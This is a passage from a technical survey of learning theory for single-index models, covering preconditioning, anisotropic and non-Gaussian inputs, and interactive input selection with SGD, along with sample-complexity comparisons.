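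Preconditioning helps when inputs vary more in some directions than others, because this can tilt the gradient away from the hidden direction u. For a target with k = 1, the average of y·x points along Σu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If half of the coordinates have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.01, and u has equal weight on both halves, the cosine between Σu and u is 0.71, and more data does not improve it. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) proves that a single full-batch SGD step can learn a badly aligned direction for this reason, even with many samples. It also shows that KFAC, an optimizer that rescales each layer's gradient by estimated covariances, corrects the error.

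### What unmodified SGD gains

Braun and colleagues' analysis of a ReLU neuron without rescaling, discussed in the section on ordinary SGD, covers Gaussian inputs with a general covariance. The number of samples depends on the *effective dimension*, which is the sum of the variances divided by the largest variance. For κ = 99 and d = 10,000, it is about 101. If θ = u, the theorem gives slightly more than 101^(k−1) samples, which for k = 4 is about a million instead of a trillion.

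This saving is a factor of 100^(k−1), which is constant if κ stays fixed while d grows. The exponent of d falls only if κ grows like a power of d. PCA pre-training is much better in this respect, since its alignment with the hidden direction does not shrink with d even when κ is fixed.

The effective dimension can also be far below d when the variances decay gradually. If the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i, the variances add up to 9.8 for d = 10,000. SGD may then need fewer than d samples, whereas the sample counts in the guarantees of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues are always at least linear in d. The theorem requires the variance along u to be comparable to the largest variance, so it does not cover a hidden direction among the coordinates that barely vary.

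The choice of loss explains part of Braun and colleagues' result. They present it as evidence that plain SGD adapts to the covariance where spherical training fails, but they also use a different loss. Their correlation loss has no squared prediction, so it lacks the force that traps the spherical neuron.

One simulation used the target z² − 1 with d = 1,000 and 40,000 samples. With input variance seven times higher along the hidden direction u than in other directions, SGD learned much faster than with equal variance in all directions. The formula for the starting correlation gives 0.083 for the unequal variance and 0.032 for the equal variance. Spherical SGD given the covariance behaved much like plain SGD.

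They also prove a lower bound for correlational queries, in which the typical correlation of two random directions replaces 1/√d. For κ = 99 and d = 10,000, this correlation is 0.014, only slightly above the 0.01 for inputs spread evenly in all directions, because a random u is nearly perpendicular to θ. The printed theorem takes the smaller of the typical correlation and 1/√d, which must be a slip, since 1/√d is always the smaller.

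### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The Hermite calculation relies on Gaussian inputs. In *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) study how much of it still holds for other input distributions when the link function is known. They first identify the property that the SGD proof needs, which is that the slope of the population loss towards u is at least of order (α − b)^(k−1) for every alignment α above a small threshold b. If b is of order 1/√d and SGD starts at an alignment a few times larger than b, about d^(k−1) samples are enough for k ≥ 3, as in the Gaussian case.

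Rotationally symmetric inputs have this property under mild conditions. The loss still depends only on α, but *Gegenbauer polynomials*, the counterpart of Hermite polynomials on a sphere, take the place of the powers α^j. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, the counterpart of α³ is

((d + 2)·α³ − 3α)/(d − 1).

A neuron whose overlap α with the hidden direction starts between 0 and about 1/√d drifts back towards the equator (α = 0), because the slope is negative there. About 16% of random starts have α above 1/√d. The threshold grows with k, but the chance of starting above it does not depend on d, so the number of random neurons needed does not grow with d.

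Loss smoothing no longer helps when the inputs lie on a sphere. Its gain for the cubic He_3 comes from differences in input length, and on the sphere all inputs have the same length. The extra term in the smoothed neuron then becomes a small function of w·x. At the best smoothing radius for Gaussian inputs with d = 10,000, this term changes the neuron by only a few per cent, so near a random start the signal is no stronger than without smoothing.

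When the inputs lack rotational symmetry, Bruna and colleagues treat their distribution as a perturbation of a Gaussian. They assume that every two-dimensional projection of the inputs is within about 1/√d of Gaussian, which changes the slope of the loss by about the same amount, up to logarithms. For k = 2, the Gaussian slope at a random start is also about 1/√d, so a moderately lucky start can make it larger than this change. For k = 3, the Gaussian slope is only 1/d, which is smaller than the change, so the proof covers only k ≤ 2. The chance of a good start now also shrinks like a power of 1/d, so the guarantee may require many restarts.

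For inputs with independent non-Gaussian coordinates, the result depends on how u is spread over them. If every coordinate is ±1 and u is the first axis, the label (u·x)² is always 1 and contains no information about u. If u has similar weight on all coordinates, u·x is a sum of many small independent terms and is close to Gaussian. Bruna and colleagues conjecture that SGD rarely visits weight vectors concentrated on a few coordinates. If so, the k = 2 result would extend to this case.

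### Inputs chosen by the learner

All the results above assume that the inputs are random. In *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Rajaraman and Han (2026) let the learner choose each input, a vector a of length 1, and observe the label f(u·a) plus noise of order 1. Bandit researchers call this problem a generalized linear bandit and treat the label as a reward that the learner also tries to maximize.

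Inputs of length 1 make the problem much noisier than Gaussian inputs, which have length about √d. For f(z) = z³ and d = 10,000, a random input has u·a ≈ 0.01, so the signal in its label is about a millionth the size of the noise. Sample counts from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

At each step, the algorithm mixes its current guess w with a random perpendicular direction Z:

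a = √(1 − σ²)·w + σ·Z.

It then takes an ordinary spherical SGD step on the squared loss. The label depends slightly on the component of Z along u, and this dependence causes the step to turn w.

The guarantees are for link functions that increase, and every such function has k = 1 because its average slope is positive. An information exponent of 1 suggests an easy problem, but the number of samples for z^p with odd p ≥ 3 depends strongly on p:

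| Method | Samples for z^p | z³ with d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs of length about 1 | d^(p+1) | 10¹⁶ |
| Inputs chosen by SGD | d^p | 10¹² |

No method that fixes its inputs in advance can beat the first row, and no interactive method can beat the second by more than logarithmic factors.

For z³, both methods start with a signal of about 3/d². With random inputs the average gradient contains the average slope of f over the whole input distribution, so the signal stays at about 3/d² as w improves, and reaching a constant alignment takes about d⁴ samples. With chosen inputs, u·a is close to a multiple of α, and the signal is proportional to the slope of f there, 3α². The first doubling of the alignment takes about d³ samples, and each later one takes about a quarter of the time of the one before. For a general convex link, the search takes about

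d²·∫ α/f′(α)² dα

samples up to logarithms, where the integral runs from about 1/√d to a constant. The slope of f at the current alignment thus determines the cost, and the Hermite coefficients do not. After the search, about d²/ε more samples raise the alignment to 1 − ε.

The proof assumes that f is known and that, for positive arguments, f is either convex or has a slope bounded below. It also needs a starting alignment of at least 1/√d, which a separate test can confirm. The published simulation uses z³ in only 20 dimensions, so it illustrates the method but does not test the exponent.

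An increasing link is close to necessary for this algorithm. Rajaraman and Han construct a link that falls from 0 to −1/3 as its argument goes from 0 to 1/3, then rises to 1/3 at 1. If SGD starts at an alignment of at most 0.1 and explores with σ ≤ 0.1, then with high probability its alignment never exceeds 0.2, because turning towards u at first lowers the labels. Setting σ = 1 avoids the problem, but the inputs are then essentially random, so choosing them no longer gives an advantage.
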